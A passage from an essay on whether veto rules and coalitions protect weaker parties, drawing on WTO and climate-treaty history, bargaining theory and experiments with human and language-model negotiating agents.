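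The investment agreement shows how hard it can be to tell whether a veto prevented any harm. The agreement would bind only the countries that join, and Van den Bossche does not see how it would otherwise hurt India. On that view, India has kept a useful agreement from more than three quarters of the membership because of unrelated grievances. India's objections include that agreements among some members violate the WTO's multilateral character and that investment lies outside its mandate. The first objection has some merit. As Trade β Blog explains, the countries that favour such agreements ultimately want them to apply to everyone. In 1945, officials who discussed settling trade terms within a nucleus of large countries similarly hoped to extend those terms to the countries left out, and the Uruguay Round showed how much a country can lose by staying outside. But about 90 developing countries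 support the investment agreement, so it is not a plan by a few large powers to dictate terms to the rest.

The United States has used consensus against weaker members more directly. *Judicial Lawmaking at the WTO* explains that under GATT, a ruling in a trade dispute had full legal force only if every member accepted it, including the one that had lost. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This change helped small countries with good cases against large ones. But appointing the judges who hear appeals still requires consensus, and in April 2025 the United States blocked the appointments for the 86th time. The appeals body stopped functioning around 2020, so a government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one can hear.

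On another occasion, the United States refused to approve the agenda of a meeting at which Venezuela was due to get a panel to examine American trade restrictions. WTO rules entitled Venezuela to that panel. The meeting did not take place, and the restrictions were not reviewed.

Van den Bossche, a former chair of the appeals body, would keep the veto for decisions that change members' rights and obligations, but would consider a vote when a member abuses it to block a purely procedural decision. This seems right for weaker members too, since a veto over an agenda or an appointment mainly helps parties that can do without the institution. Van den Bossche also favours requiring members that object to explain why and keep negotiating, as China has suggested. That would expose objections unrelated to the decision. But explaining also weakens a weak party's position, because stronger parties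 learn from its reasons how little they need to offer.

### When no agreement is the result

At the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, members could not agree on their main business, which included renewing a 28-year-old ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions, such as downloads. According to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026), the United States wanted a long-term extension and would not accept a limited one, while Brazil would not go much beyond two years. The ban lapsed. India blocked the investment agreement again. Members did agree to continue talks on fishing subsidies and to improve how developing countries fare under food safety and product standards. IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* calls these decisions small but significant.

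Here, a failure to agree ended a rule that had lasted almost three decades, although people often describe consensus as favouring the status quo. A veto protects whoever prefers the default outcome, which means the rule's supporters if it continues until members change it, and its opponents if it expires unless members renew it.

The talks on a plastics treaty show what happens when the default suits one side much better than the other. Countries began negotiating in 2022 and planned to finish within two years, but sessions in Busan and Geneva ended without agreement, the second in August 2025. Jendrischik (2026), in *Plastikabkommen*, puts the next round in March 2027. The main dispute is over whether the treaty should limit how much plastic the world makes or deal only with waste. About 100 countries want it to address production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers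 oppose any limit, since most plastic comes from oil and gas. India also opposes a cap, and at an informal meeting in Nairobi in June 2026 its delegation insisted that countries take all decisions by consensus, as *India Seeks Plastic Pollution Consensus, Safeguards Development Rights* (2026) reports.

These countries have influenced the draft without vetoing a finished treaty. Julio Cordano, who chairs the talks, has written a guide for negotiators with optional wording that would exclude plastic production, or only its level, from the treaty's scope. In December 2026, KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* quoted a campaigner who said the guide "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". Cordano replied that everybody must be able to accept the final treaty. Delegates can still strike the wording, and the EU has said that it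 cannot accept a treaty only on waste. But a chair who needs every country's agreement has to pay most attention to the countries most willing to leave without a treaty.

Micronesia has the same right as Saudi Arabia to block a plastics treaty, but it loses far more by using it. Micronesia is a small island state whose negotiator wants the treaty to address the fossil fuels used to make plastic. If it blocks a weak treaty, it gets no treaty and plastic keeps washing ashore, whereas an oil exporter that blocks a strong treaty goes on selling oil.

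### Which harms consensus prevented

The strongest argument for consensus is that a state never has to accept an agreement worse than its fallback, provided it is present, understands the text and can withstand outside pressure. The refusal in Cancún comes closest to demonstrating this, although it shows only that poor countries avoided obligations they expected to be bad for them. Many small states could not have made that judgement reliably on every subject, since most of the negotiators whom Jones and Deere Birkbeck interviewed lacked clear priorities. A veto is of little use to a state that cannot tell which texts to reject, and AI agents that miscalculate what a contract is worth have the same difficulty.

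Consensus has prevented harmful exclusion only within the organisation that uses it. While a WTO member objects, the others cannot change the organisation's rules at its expense, but they can leave, as the United States and the European Community did, or make their own arrangements. Participants in the e-commerce agreement have already set up an interim arrangement, and Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) covers the dispute over its status. A member's protection therefore depends on how much the others would lose by going elsewhere.

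Little evidence suggests that consensus has secured small states a larger share of the gains. Steinberg finds roughly even results when rounds begin, but at that point the strong states still need the others to join the talks and have not yet asked them for anything binding. Later, a veto improves a small state's share only if the strong states would rather make concessions to win its consent than go without the agreement, and if the small state can hold out until they do.

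A protocol for AI agents could easily remove one weakness of consensus, that absence counts as agreement, by requiring an explicit yes from every party. It would be much harder to stop a large buyer from moving its business to another platform and inviting its suppliers to follow. A supplier with no other customer of that size would probably go, much as the members of the old GATT did.

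## Would a veto for every AI agent protect the weaker ones?

When two agents negotiate a sale, each already has a veto, because there is no deal unless both accept. The seller who let the goods go for 50, for example, could have refused. Giving every agent a veto would therefore change nothing in most of the AI experiments described so far, where the weaker side lost by agreeing to poor terms. A veto rule matters only when three or more parties negotiate and some of them could otherwise adopt an agreement over another's objection. In those negotiations, a veto seems to protect weaker parties well against harmful exclusion, as long as they can tell a bad deal from a good one. It does much less to increase their share, and it makes agreement harder to reach.

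### Dividing a dollar by vote

Economists usually study the question with a model that Baron and Ferejohn published in 1989. A group has a dollar to divide. A random draw picks one member to propose a division, and everyone votes on it. If the proposal gets enough votes, the game ends. If not, the dollar shrinks a little and another draw picks the next proposer.

Suppose five players are dividing a dollar and the discount factor is 0.9, which means that a tenth of the money disappears after every failed vote. Before each proposer is drawn, all five players are in the same position, so each can expect a fifth of whatever is left. If the first proposal fails, that is a fifth of 90 cents, or 18 cents, so a player who cares only about money accepts any offer of at least that much. The proposer offers 18 cents to as many players as the rule requires and keeps the rest. Under majority rule it needs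 two votes besides its own, so it keeps 64 cents and the other two players get nothing. Under unanimity it needs all four of the other votes, so it keeps 28 cents.

*Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2018) gives the general formula. With *N* players, *q* votes needed and a discount factor of *δ*, the proposer keeps 1 − (*q* − 1) × *δ*/*N*, and each player whose vote it secures gets *δ*/*N*.

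A vote costs 18 cents under both rules, so the veto only increases the number of votes the proposer has to buy. Each player expects 20 cents before the first draw under either rule, so in this model the veto spreads the money more evenly without making anyone richer on average.

Even that much depends on the draw for who proposes. If the same player proposed in every round, the others would gain nothing by waiting, and the proposer could keep practically the whole dollar under either rule. A veto would then guarantee the others only their fallback, which is zero here. Likewise, the seller who faces a single offer of 41 is guaranteed only the seller's own fallback.

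The veto does remove the risk of being left out of a deal. If delay cost nothing, the formula would give the proposer 60 cents under majority rule but only 20 cents, an equal share, under unanimity. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Frechette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) explains that players accept a small share under majority rule because the next coalition might leave them out altogether. With a veto, only the cost of waiting pushes them to settle.

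Extra votes are a poor substitute for a veto, because they help weaker agents only if they change which groups can win. In one version that Frechette and colleagues tested, two players controlled 45 votes each and the third controlled 9, with 50 needed to pass a proposal. Any two of the three could form a majority, so in theory the player with 9 votes had as much bargaining power as the others. The results fitted this prediction better than the older idea that players' shares are proportional to their votes.

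In experiments, proposers usually take less than the model predicts. Frechette and colleagues found that the players whose votes they needed refused shares as small as the model predicts. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) suggests that proposers who cannot work out how later rounds would go may also offer a more equal split to be safe. A very capable AI agent would have less need for that caution. If so, the choice between majority rule and unanimity could matter more among AI agents than among students, although this is a guess.

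### When the fallbacks differ

In the basic model, nobody gets anything without an agreement. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, gave the players different fallbacks and assumed that each failed vote might end the negotiation for good. Under unanimity, a player then expects

fallback + (budget − sum of all fallbacks) ÷ number of players.

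If three players have 100 to divide and fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40, the surplus is 40 and each player's share of it is 13.3. They expect 13.3, 33.3 and 53.3. Nash's solution gives the same amounts, and the risk of a breakdown doesn't affect them.

Majority rule reverses the order of the players' payoffs. If each failed vote has a one-in-three chance of ending the talks, the player with no fallback expects 43, the middle player expects 34, and the player with a fallback of 40 expects 24, which is 16 below its fallback. The player with the highest fallback has the least to fear from a breakdown, so it needs the largest share to agree, and the other two do better by making a deal without it. The player with no fallback will agree to the smallest share, so every coalition includes it.

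The two kinds of weakness call for different rules. A veto protects a principal with a good fallback and a poor negotiator, which has a lot to lose from being outvoted. A principal with nothing to fall back on expects more than three times as much under majority rule as under unanimity, at least when the parties can divide the gains freely and any of them can serve as a partner. Under unanimity, it gets an equal share of the surplus added to a fallback worth nothing. Similarly, in the plastics talks, an oil exporter that can do without a treaty gets more from its veto than Micronesia does.

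Majority rule can also give a player reason to vote for a deal worth less than its fallback. Suppose someone offers 30 to the player whose fallback is 40. If it votes no and the proposal fails, there is a one-in-three chance that the talks end and it gets 40. Otherwise the talks go to another round, from which it expects only 24. That averages about 29, so it should take the 30. Miller and colleagues show that in some cases every player, including those who voted yes, ends up worse off than without any agreement. Instructing an agent to reject everything below its principal's fallback could therefore hurt the principal under majority rule, but it is safe under unanimity because the others cannot go ahead without the agent's consent.

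### What people did with a veto

Miller and colleagues then had 240 students in Bilbao play the game in groups of three, half of them under each rule. These were the average payoffs when the fallbacks were 0, 20 and 40:

| Player's fallback | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 32.4 | 27.0 |
| 40 | 30.4 | 44.2 |
| All three together | 95.3 | 83.7 |

The veto protected the player it was meant to protect, the one with a fallback of 40, who finished about 4 above that fallback under unanimity and almost 10 below it under majority rule. However, the first proposal passed 78% of the time under majority rule and only 30% of the time under unanimity, and many negotiations ended by chance before the group agreed. The three players would have had 60 between them without an agreement, and an agreement could add another 40. Groups realised about 35 of that 40 under majority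 rule and 24 under unanimity.

Students with a veto often turned down offers that, in theory, they should have accepted. When all three had a fallback of 20, an almost exactly equal split passed 85% of the time under unanimity, but a split of 40, 30 and 30, which is close to the theoretical prediction, passed only 38% of the time. Players with a fallback of zero who cast the only vote against a proposal lost substantially on average by doing so, which shows that a veto can hurt the party with the most to lose from a breakdown.

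Some made the opposite mistake. In games with fallbacks of 0, 0 and 60, a few players with a fallback of 60 voted for a split that gave them 40. Under unanimity these players earned 58.7 on average, slightly less than the 60 they could have guaranteed themselves by vetoing every proposal.

Delay can be worthwhile when the amount to divide might grow, but a majority can settle too early because its members fear that a later coalition will leave them out. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2024) shows that in theory bargainers never settle too early under unanimity, and its experiment supported the prediction.

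### Talking before the vote

The students in Bilbao could not talk to each other, but AI agents that bargain in prose can exchange as many messages as the protocol allows. Agranov and Tergiman tested how communication affects bargaining under each rule. Groups of five divided 250 tokens and lost a fifth of the money after each failed vote. In some sessions, players could send public or private messages before the proposer made an offer.

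Under majority rule, letting players send messages increased the proposer's share. In *Communication in multilateral bargaining* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2014), proposers took 110 tokens on average without messages and 144 with them, while the theory predicts 170. Players privately told the proposer how little they would accept, and others undercut them. One would offer a vote for 50 tokens and another for 40. Almost 90% of the messages about prices were private, so players were in effect bidding against each other without seeing the other bids.

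Under unanimity, group members had no reason to bid against each other for a place in the deal, because the proposer needed everyone's vote. Proposers whose first offer passed kept an average of 64 tokens without messages and 50 with them, which is exactly a fifth of the total. About 94% of the first offers that passed were equal splits. Groups that could exchange messages voted down 7% of first proposals, compared with 44% in groups that could not, so they received 99% of the available money rather than 85%. Most of the messages were public, and four in five conversations included an appeal to fairness.

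This suggests that deals fail under a veto partly because the parties do not communicate. It also suggests that private messages to the proposer are risky for weaker agents under majority rule, because an agent that reveals its limit too easily would be the first to underbid the others. Appeals to fairness may not work on an AI agent instructed to maximise its principal's payoff. The students also had equal fallbacks, which made an equal split an obvious request. Firms with different costs and alternatives have no such obvious split to propose.

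### A direct test with AI agents

Ali (2026) tested the voting rule in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. Three copies of a language model each represented a group and were told to get the best payoff for it. One copy made a single final offer, all three voted, and if the offer failed, every group got its fallback.

GPT-4.1 played the first set of games, choosing from eight plans. In twelve of these games, the groups' interests conflicted and exactly one plan left all three groups better off. Ali ran every game under both majority rule and unanimity, and in two versions. In one version the proposer saw only which plans the others had nominated, and in the other it also saw their messages. The twelve games therefore produced 24 final offers under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and all 15 left one group below its fallback. Under unanimity, only two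 passed, and both left all three groups better off.

Requiring three yes votes would have blocked all 15 harmful deals, because the agents that stood to lose had voted against them. But the veto worked mainly by preventing agreement. In 22 of the 24 cases the groups were left with their fallbacks, even though a plan that would have helped all three agents was always on the list. The proposer put that plan to a vote only twice, and the other two agents never suggested it in 24 counteroffers. Messages had helped the students, but here seeing them had no clear effect on how much the proposer conceded.

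Unanimity still raised the lowest payoff by about 5 points on a 100-point scale across these games and six others in which the groups' interests aligned.

Ali then looked at why the good plans never came to a vote. A different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played 60 new games under unanimity with only four possible outcomes. The group that would lose from the proposer's favourite plan could first make a public request for another one. In one game, the payoffs were as follows:

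| Outcome | Proposer's group | Group that made the request | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan it requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The second group's agent rightly voted no, and everyone got the fallback. By demanding too much, the proposer left its own group 16 points worse off than it would have been under the compromise the proposer liked best. A record of the vote alone would make the second agent look like the obstacle, although it had asked for a deal that would have benefited all three groups.

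It did so in all 60 games. The proposer had everyone's payoffs and the rule requiring three yes votes, yet only six games ended in an agreement that benefited all three. Ali gave a second copy of the proposer the same information plus a column showing how many groups would gain from each plan. With that column, 31 of 60 games ended in a mutually beneficial agreement. So a proposer that has everyone's payoffs may still fail to work out which offers will pass, and giving it a simple count of the groups that would gain helps a lot.

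The increase was larger in an earlier round of 60 games, from 1 to 37, but the second proposer also got a reminder of the voting rule, so the column alone may not explain the difference.

The 31 is less impressive than it looks because two of the four outcomes in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have offered one of them half the time. Putting the requested plan to a vote would have meant offering a good deal in all 60 games, although Ali didn't test how the agents would have voted. In real negotiations the payoffs are also private, so a platform could count how many parties a plan benefits only if they told it what the plan was worth to them, and each would have a reason to misreport.

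The voters made no mistakes. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the agent that stood to lose rejected all 83 offers that would have hurt its group.

One model played all three roles in each set of games, so Ali's results do not show what happens when a strong agent proposes and a weak one votes. A veto might protect the weak agent less in that case, because it makes errors when voting, or it might lead to fewer failed offers, because a stronger proposer can better predict which offers will be rejected.

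### Recognising a losing deal

The 83 correct vetoes came from an agent that Ali had chosen for its ability to veto correctly. Before the Qwen games, each candidate model took a test of 24 decisions and had to get at least 23 right, including every case in which its vote would stop a losing offer. Ali excluded a smaller model that got 22 right. During the games, the voters also saw their payoffs with and without the offer side by side, whereas an agent in the supply negotiations had to work out the value of a contract itself.

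*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) shows how often lighter models vote for a deal that is worth less to them than no deal. Five agents negotiated over projects such as a drone delivery service, with five issues to settle and four options for each. Every agent had private scores for the options and a minimum total, equal to the score it would get without a deal. A deal needed four of the five votes. The table gives the results when all five agents used the same model.

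| Model | Games that ended in agreement | Agreements in which a party accepted less than its fallback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |

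GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning agreed to almost everything, so its vote gave its principal very little protection. The same model did far better when it reasoned before voting, which costs a little more per decision. A principal with a weak agent may benefit more from paying for that reasoning than from having a formal right to refuse.

The DeepSeek model reached agreement in nearly every game and almost never accepted less than its fallback, so an agent can protect its principal's minimum without preventing a deal.

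A protocol could also use software, rather than the agent, to check whether a deal meets a party's minimum. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) built games that checked the final deal against each party's minimum score in this way. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the main comparison, proposed deals below its own minimum 19% of the time, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4. With an automatic check, a weak agent's voting mistakes no longer matter. But the check requires the true minimum and a score for every possible deal, which few principals could supply for a contract with many clauses.

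### Vetoes for some and not for others

The games of Abdelnabi and colleagues are also among the earliest tests of AI agents with unequal voting rights. Six parties negotiated over a project such as an airport. A deal needed the support of five of them, including the company proposing the project and the authority paying for it, so only those two had a veto.

When GPT-4 played all six parties, the final deal met the requirement in 81% of games but satisfied all six in only 33%. In almost half of the games, then, one of the parties without a veto got less than its minimum, even though 12 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. The 33% does not measure how often the agents would have agreed under unanimity, because the rules required only five parties to agree and the agents might have searched harder if they had needed the sixth.

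An agent with bad intentions can exploit another party's lack of a veto. In one version, Abdelnabi and colleagues told an agent to isolate one party by pushing for deals that party would oppose but others might support. The target got a lower score in the final deal, and the attack worked especially well when the attacker's preferences matched those of the two parties with vetoes.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also mixed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the same game, which is the closest thing to a test of unequal capability under a voting rule. When GPT-3.5 played the parties that stood to benefit from the project, the success rate fell from 81% to 62%. When it played the company proposing the project, the rate fell to 50% and everyone ended up worse off. GPT-3.5 agents could also score lower than GPT-4 had in the same roles. The company had a veto and made the final offer, so even considerable formal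 power did not make up for poor negotiating. The models are now three years old. The voting rule was also the same throughout, so the comparison doesn't show whether a veto for the weaker agents would have helped them.

### Who else gets a veto

Giving every agent a veto also gives one to agents that want the talks to fail. In the games of Sarker and colleagues, one of the five parties secretly preferred no agreement and had a private minimum that no deal could reach. Under unanimity, it could have blocked every deal. The games required only four votes, which made agreement possible, but whenever that party voted no, the other four all had to vote yes, so each of them effectively had a veto.

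Honest agents often blocked deals they should have accepted. Every game had several deals that all four honest parties could accept, yet more than half of the games with Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast failed. The two honest agents instructed to bargain hard rejected between 72% and 81% of the offers that were better than their fallback, to try to get better ones. In many failed games, one of them voted with the saboteur against a deal that every honest party should have accepted. That agent had usually identified the saboteur but rarely recognised that its own vote was now decisive.

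Sarker and colleagues had the agents rate each other's trustworthiness after each game and told them how to use the ratings. With Grok, this raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points. The ratings without the instructions made no significant difference. A rule that prevents one refusal from stopping a deal limits the damage a saboteur can do, but it would also have let the other four agents outvote a weak party with a legitimate objection, because the votes alone don't show whether a refusal is sabotage or a legitimate objection.

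Refusing also reveals information, even when the agent doesn't explain its vote. If an agent's limit is a whole number from 1 to 512, and each vote shows whether a proposal was above or below it, someone who always proposes the middle of the remaining range can find the limit in nine proposals.

This matters most when the stronger agent makes the offers. It can test the weaker agent's limit with a few proposals, then offer slightly more than that limit, and the weaker agent will correctly vote yes. Capping the number of offers would make the limit harder to find, but it would also leave less time to find a deal that suits everyone.

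## Do weaker parties gain by negotiating as a group?

A refusal gives a party leverage only if it leaves the other side worse off. A large buyer turned down by one small supplier can call the next, and larger states can press a small state that objects to a treaty until it gives in. Refusing together sometimes changes this. Suppliers that a buyer could otherwise play off against each other can gain a lot by forming a group. Parties whose consent the other side needs anyway have less to gain, and in some models they lose.

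### Island states in the climate talks

A treaty caucus pools its members' staff and expertise, settles their disagreements in private and then presents a common position. The pooling alone is valuable for very small delegations. In 1990, 24 island countries formed the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), which had grown to 39 members by 2011. Together, the 39 had less than 1% of the world's land, people, economic output or greenhouse gas emissions. Betzold, Castro and Weiler (2012), in *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*, explain that many members could send only one or two delegates, so they could participate fully in the early talks only by sharing the work.

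The islands soon won their own seat on the Bureau, the committee that steers the talks, where until then only the UN's five regional groups had been represented. They later won seats on the boards of several climate funds. EBSCO credits the alliance with a large part in getting the 1.5°C limit into the 2015 Paris Agreement and with leading the campaign for a fund to pay for climate damage, which countries agreed to create in 2022. However, the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own emission cuts, so the limit doesn't oblige any country to cut enough to meet it. The alliance has achieved all this without a fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter (Wilkinson and Gmeiner, 2025, *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight*).

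It is hard to say how much of this came from the islands acting as a group, because they also had good scientific evidence, a moral case few governments wanted to dispute, a skilled first chair and EU support.

Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, comes closest to measuring whether weaker parties gain by negotiating as a group. He interviewed delegates, coded their statements, and measured how far the state of the talks was from each country's original position on eight issues, giving more weight to the issues the country cared about most. The size of a country's economy, how extreme its positions were and how vulnerable it was to climate change mattered most to its success, so economic power still counted despite the caucuses. But the scores are for single countries and don't show what the islands would have got without their alliance.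 Five years later, Betzold and Castro (2017), in *Coalition Dynamics in Climate Negotiations*, were still proposing research on whether coalitions make negotiations more equal for small states.

The alliance has also found it harder to stay united. Low-lying atolls such as Tuvalu fear for their existence, forested members such as Papua New Guinea want payments for keeping their forests, and Singapore worries about rules on shipping fuel. Between 1995 and 2005, most of the islands' written proposals came from the alliance as a whole. From 2006, most members also submitted at least one proposal without the alliance. Betzold and colleagues still judge that the alliance has stayed cohesive, and the separate proposals may even have helped, because members could pursue their own concerns without leaving.

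### Medicines at Doha and farming at Cancún

In 2001, developing countries feared that the WTO's patent rules, which they had accepted in the Uruguay Round, would keep them from getting cheap medicines. They could not rewrite the rules, so they joined health campaigners in presenting the issue as one of public health instead of trade (Odell 2009, *Reframing the issue*). That November, ministers meeting in Doha declared that the patent agreement "does not and should not prevent" governments from protecting public health.

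The journal article *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* argues that these countries avoided being outmanoeuvred by the EU and the United States because they formed a coalition and kept it together throughout. Their gains were limited. The declaration confirmed freedoms that the patent agreement already gave them and left the problem of countries that cannot make drugs themselves for later talks.

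Two years later, in Cancún, a larger coalition formed over farming. The United States and the EU had just published a joint proposal that required little change to their own subsidy programmes. Countries that had counted on one or the other for support responded by forming the G22, also known as the G20, led by Brazil, China and India. *Bargaining Together in Cancun* (Narlikar and Tussie, 2003), which draws on interviews with delegates at the conference, describes it as a very unlikely alliance. Brazil and Argentina wanted to export more food, while India wanted to shield hundreds of millions of small farmers from imports. The group combined both aims in one proposal, with deep cuts for rich countries and exceptions for developing ones.

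The United States reportedly tried to split the group by offering some Central American members larger import quotas at low tariffs and threatening to slow regional trade integration. Such offers can break up a coalition, because once one member leaves, the others fear standing alone and follow. Many observers expected this in the last days, but the group held together, mainly because Brazil, China and India showed no sign of giving way, so the smaller members had no reason to think it was about to collapse.

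The G22 held together, but the conference ended without agreement and the group got none of its demands. The immediate cause was a dispute over investment and related subjects. Botswana, speaking for the African Union, rejected any deal that included even one of these subjects, and South Korea rejected any deal that left one out. Narlikar and Tussie think the G22's dissatisfaction would probably have prevented consensus anyway. The group had demanded a great deal and offered little in return. Part of the trouble is that a joint position is hard to change, since every item in it matters to some member. Several delegates said it was difficult enough to agree on one common position, let alone a fallback.

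Other groups did worse. In the 1980s, ten developing countries, including Brazil and India, tried to keep services out of the next trade round and refused to consult the developing countries that were willing to discuss them. Twenty of the willing countries then joined nine smaller rich ones, and their draft became the basis for the Uruguay Round. At Doha, the medicines coalition held together, but a group that opposed new talks on investment broke up near the end of the conference. The medicines coalition's members all shared a single aim, so the other side had little to offer any one of them separately.

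### One buyer and two sellers

Suppose two sellers, each with a cost of 40, offer the same good to a buyer who needs only one and values it at 100. If one seller asks for 70, the other can ask for 69, and they undercut each other until the price falls to 40. The buyer gains 60 and the sellers gain nothing. If the sellers instead negotiate as one and split the surplus evenly with the buyer, the price is 70. They then share the gain of 30 equally, so each gets 15 whichever one supplies the good.

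Now suppose the two sellers each own half of a plot of land, the buyer has no use for either half alone, and the sale of both would again create a surplus of 60. No deal happens unless all three agree. If they bargain as equals, each gets 20. If the two sellers merge into one bargainer, they and the buyer get 30 each, and the sellers split theirs into 15 each. Merging therefore shifts 10 of the surplus from the sellers to the buyer. The economist John Harsanyi described this result, now known as the joint-bargaining paradox, in 1977.

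The difference is whether the buyer needs only one of the sellers or both. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, reached the corresponding result for two groups of workers facing one firm. The workers form a joint union if the firm can use one group in place of the other, and separate unions if it needs both.

As a rule of thumb, sellers gain by negotiating as a group if the buyer would lose more if they all walked away together than the sum of what it would lose if each walked away while the others stayed. With the competing sellers, the buyer would lose 60 if both left and nothing if only one did, so they gain by grouping. With the plot, the buyer would lose 60 if both sellers left, but also 60 if either one did. The separate losses add up to 120, so those sellers do not gain by grouping. Most of a large retailer's suppliers resemble the competing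 sellers.

A seller who stays out of the group can greatly reduce the members' gain. If a third seller with a cost of 45 doesn't join, the buyer can get the good for about 45, and the two members gain at most 2.50 each instead of 15.

### Why small states form groups anyway

Under consensus each small state has a veto, so small states seem to be in the same position as the owners of the plot, and the paradox would suggest that they should stay separate. They negotiate as a group partly because pressure from larger states often keeps a small state from using its veto alone, so the larger states may get its consent without conceding anything.

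The other reason is that members of a caucus, unlike parties that merge, keep their separate seats, votes and turns to speak. In the paradox, the two owners lose because merging reduces the number of parties who can make proposals from three to two. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) tested this explanation in a model where two small parties bargain with a larger one and create no extra value without it. Each small party expects 1.135 if it bargains alone and 1.125 if it joins a bloc that proposes no more often than a single party. If the bloc's chance to propose grows with its size, each member expects 1.167. In a variant where the two small parties could also profit from dealing with each other, they gained by forming a bloc under both rules. The published version, Vidal-Puga (2012), shows that the paradox disappears in all games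 where a party adds more value the larger the group it joins, provided that members keep their chances to propose.

Whether a group gains can also depend on whether its members keep the right to reject a deal. In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai considers two cautious bargainers, to whom each extra unit of money matters less than the one before, and a third who is not cautious. Bargaining separately, the cautious pair get half the money between them. If one of them represents both, they get only a third. But they can get two thirds if both must still approve the deal and they sign a contract giving one of them a larger share of each additional unit the group wins. That member then has good reason to hold out for more, and the third bargainer has to satisfy the toughest member of the group.

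A group can also gain if its members have a worthwhile alternative to dealing with the other side. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend Nash's solution to groups and treat what a group could earn on its own as its minimum share. When three equal parties divide 60, each gets 20, so any two already get 40 together. If two of them could earn 30 together elsewhere, nothing changes, but if they could earn 50, they get 25 each and the third party gets only 10. For AI agents, having a second buyer willing to deal with the whole group might therefore help more than forming the group.

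Size alone may not help a group. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, find that a group's total share doesn't depend on how many members it has but rises with the size of the majority it needs to approve a deal. A higher threshold also makes the division within the group more equal. But it makes the group more rigid, which was the G22's problem.

### Experiments with people

Laboratory results are less favourable to groups than the example of the competing sellers. In *Unity suggests strength* (2003), two players bargained with a third, either separately or after forming a joint venture. Theory predicted that they would stay separate, because only one of them had anything to gain by merging, but many merged anyway. Merging had no significant effect on their payoffs, but it reduced the third player's, because the merged players became more ambitious and talks broke down more often. In an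 earlier experiment, *Decentralized versus collective bargaining* (Berninghaus, Güth and Lechler, 2002), joint bargaining could raise, lower or leave unchanged what the two players got, depending on the payoffs. People responded sensibly to these differences, but not as Nash's solution predicts.

*The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (2023) suggests a reason groups ask for more. In its model, members disagree about strategy because they don't know how firm the other side is. An aggressive offer tests this, and the response reduces their disagreement. Every member therefore favours a tougher offer than it would make alone, even though this makes the talks more likely to fail. A party with a poor fallback loses the most if they fail, and that poor fallback may be why it joined the group.

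### Groups of AI agents

AI agents can form groups, but not very reliably. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had agents running on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 sort themselves into teams in 2,400 trials. They counted a result as stable if no agent preferred another team. With ordinary prompts, 41.8% of the results were stable. Asking the agents to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and giving them a five-step procedure for comparing teams raised it to 73.2%. Stability depended most on whether an agent gave the same answer when asked the same question again.

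These are old models, and newer ones are probably more consistent. But the agents were forming teams for tasks, and no stronger party was trying to lure anyone away. Even with the best procedure and no side offers, more than a quarter of the results were unstable. Guo and colleagues also describe a case in which a weak agent wants to join a strong one that prefers to work alone. So weak agents may end up grouped with each other, which adds numbers but little skill. As noted earlier, more capable agents may use coalitions to increase their advantage.

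Unlike island states, a group of principals with AI agents has little need to pool staff, but it can share the cost of a better agent. In the first section, a seller's agent sold the goods for 50 when equally skilled agents would have settled at 70. If a thousand such sellers, each dealing with a different buyer, together hired one strong negotiator, each might gain up to 30 instead of 10, without any joint refusal. A better agent wouldn't help the two sellers competing for one buyer, because the buyer can always turn to the other seller unless both refuse jointly.

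Weaker parties can share information more easily than they can share a negotiator. The owner of the broken bike in Anthropic's market could not have known how much more a better agent would get from the same buyer. A shared record of past prices would have given even the weaker agent a figure to hold out for, at least for goods that many people sell.

Letting the members' agents confer privately before they answer an offer could also stop them from undercutting each other, as students did under majority rule in Agranov and Tergiman's experiment. But if the agents share their limit prices there, one careless or disloyal member can expose everyone's. Discussing only the joint offer would be safer.

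A negotiator that acts for several principals also has to decide whose interests come first. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) offers a tool that might help the principals check how it chose. The tool simulates the negotiations that form a Belgian government, with language-model agents playing the parties, and traces every clause of the final agreement to a party and a passage in its manifesto. The developers also compared the result with the agreement the real parties adopted. A group of suppliers could use the same kind of tracing to see which members' demands its negotiator kept and which it traded away.

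### Keeping the members in

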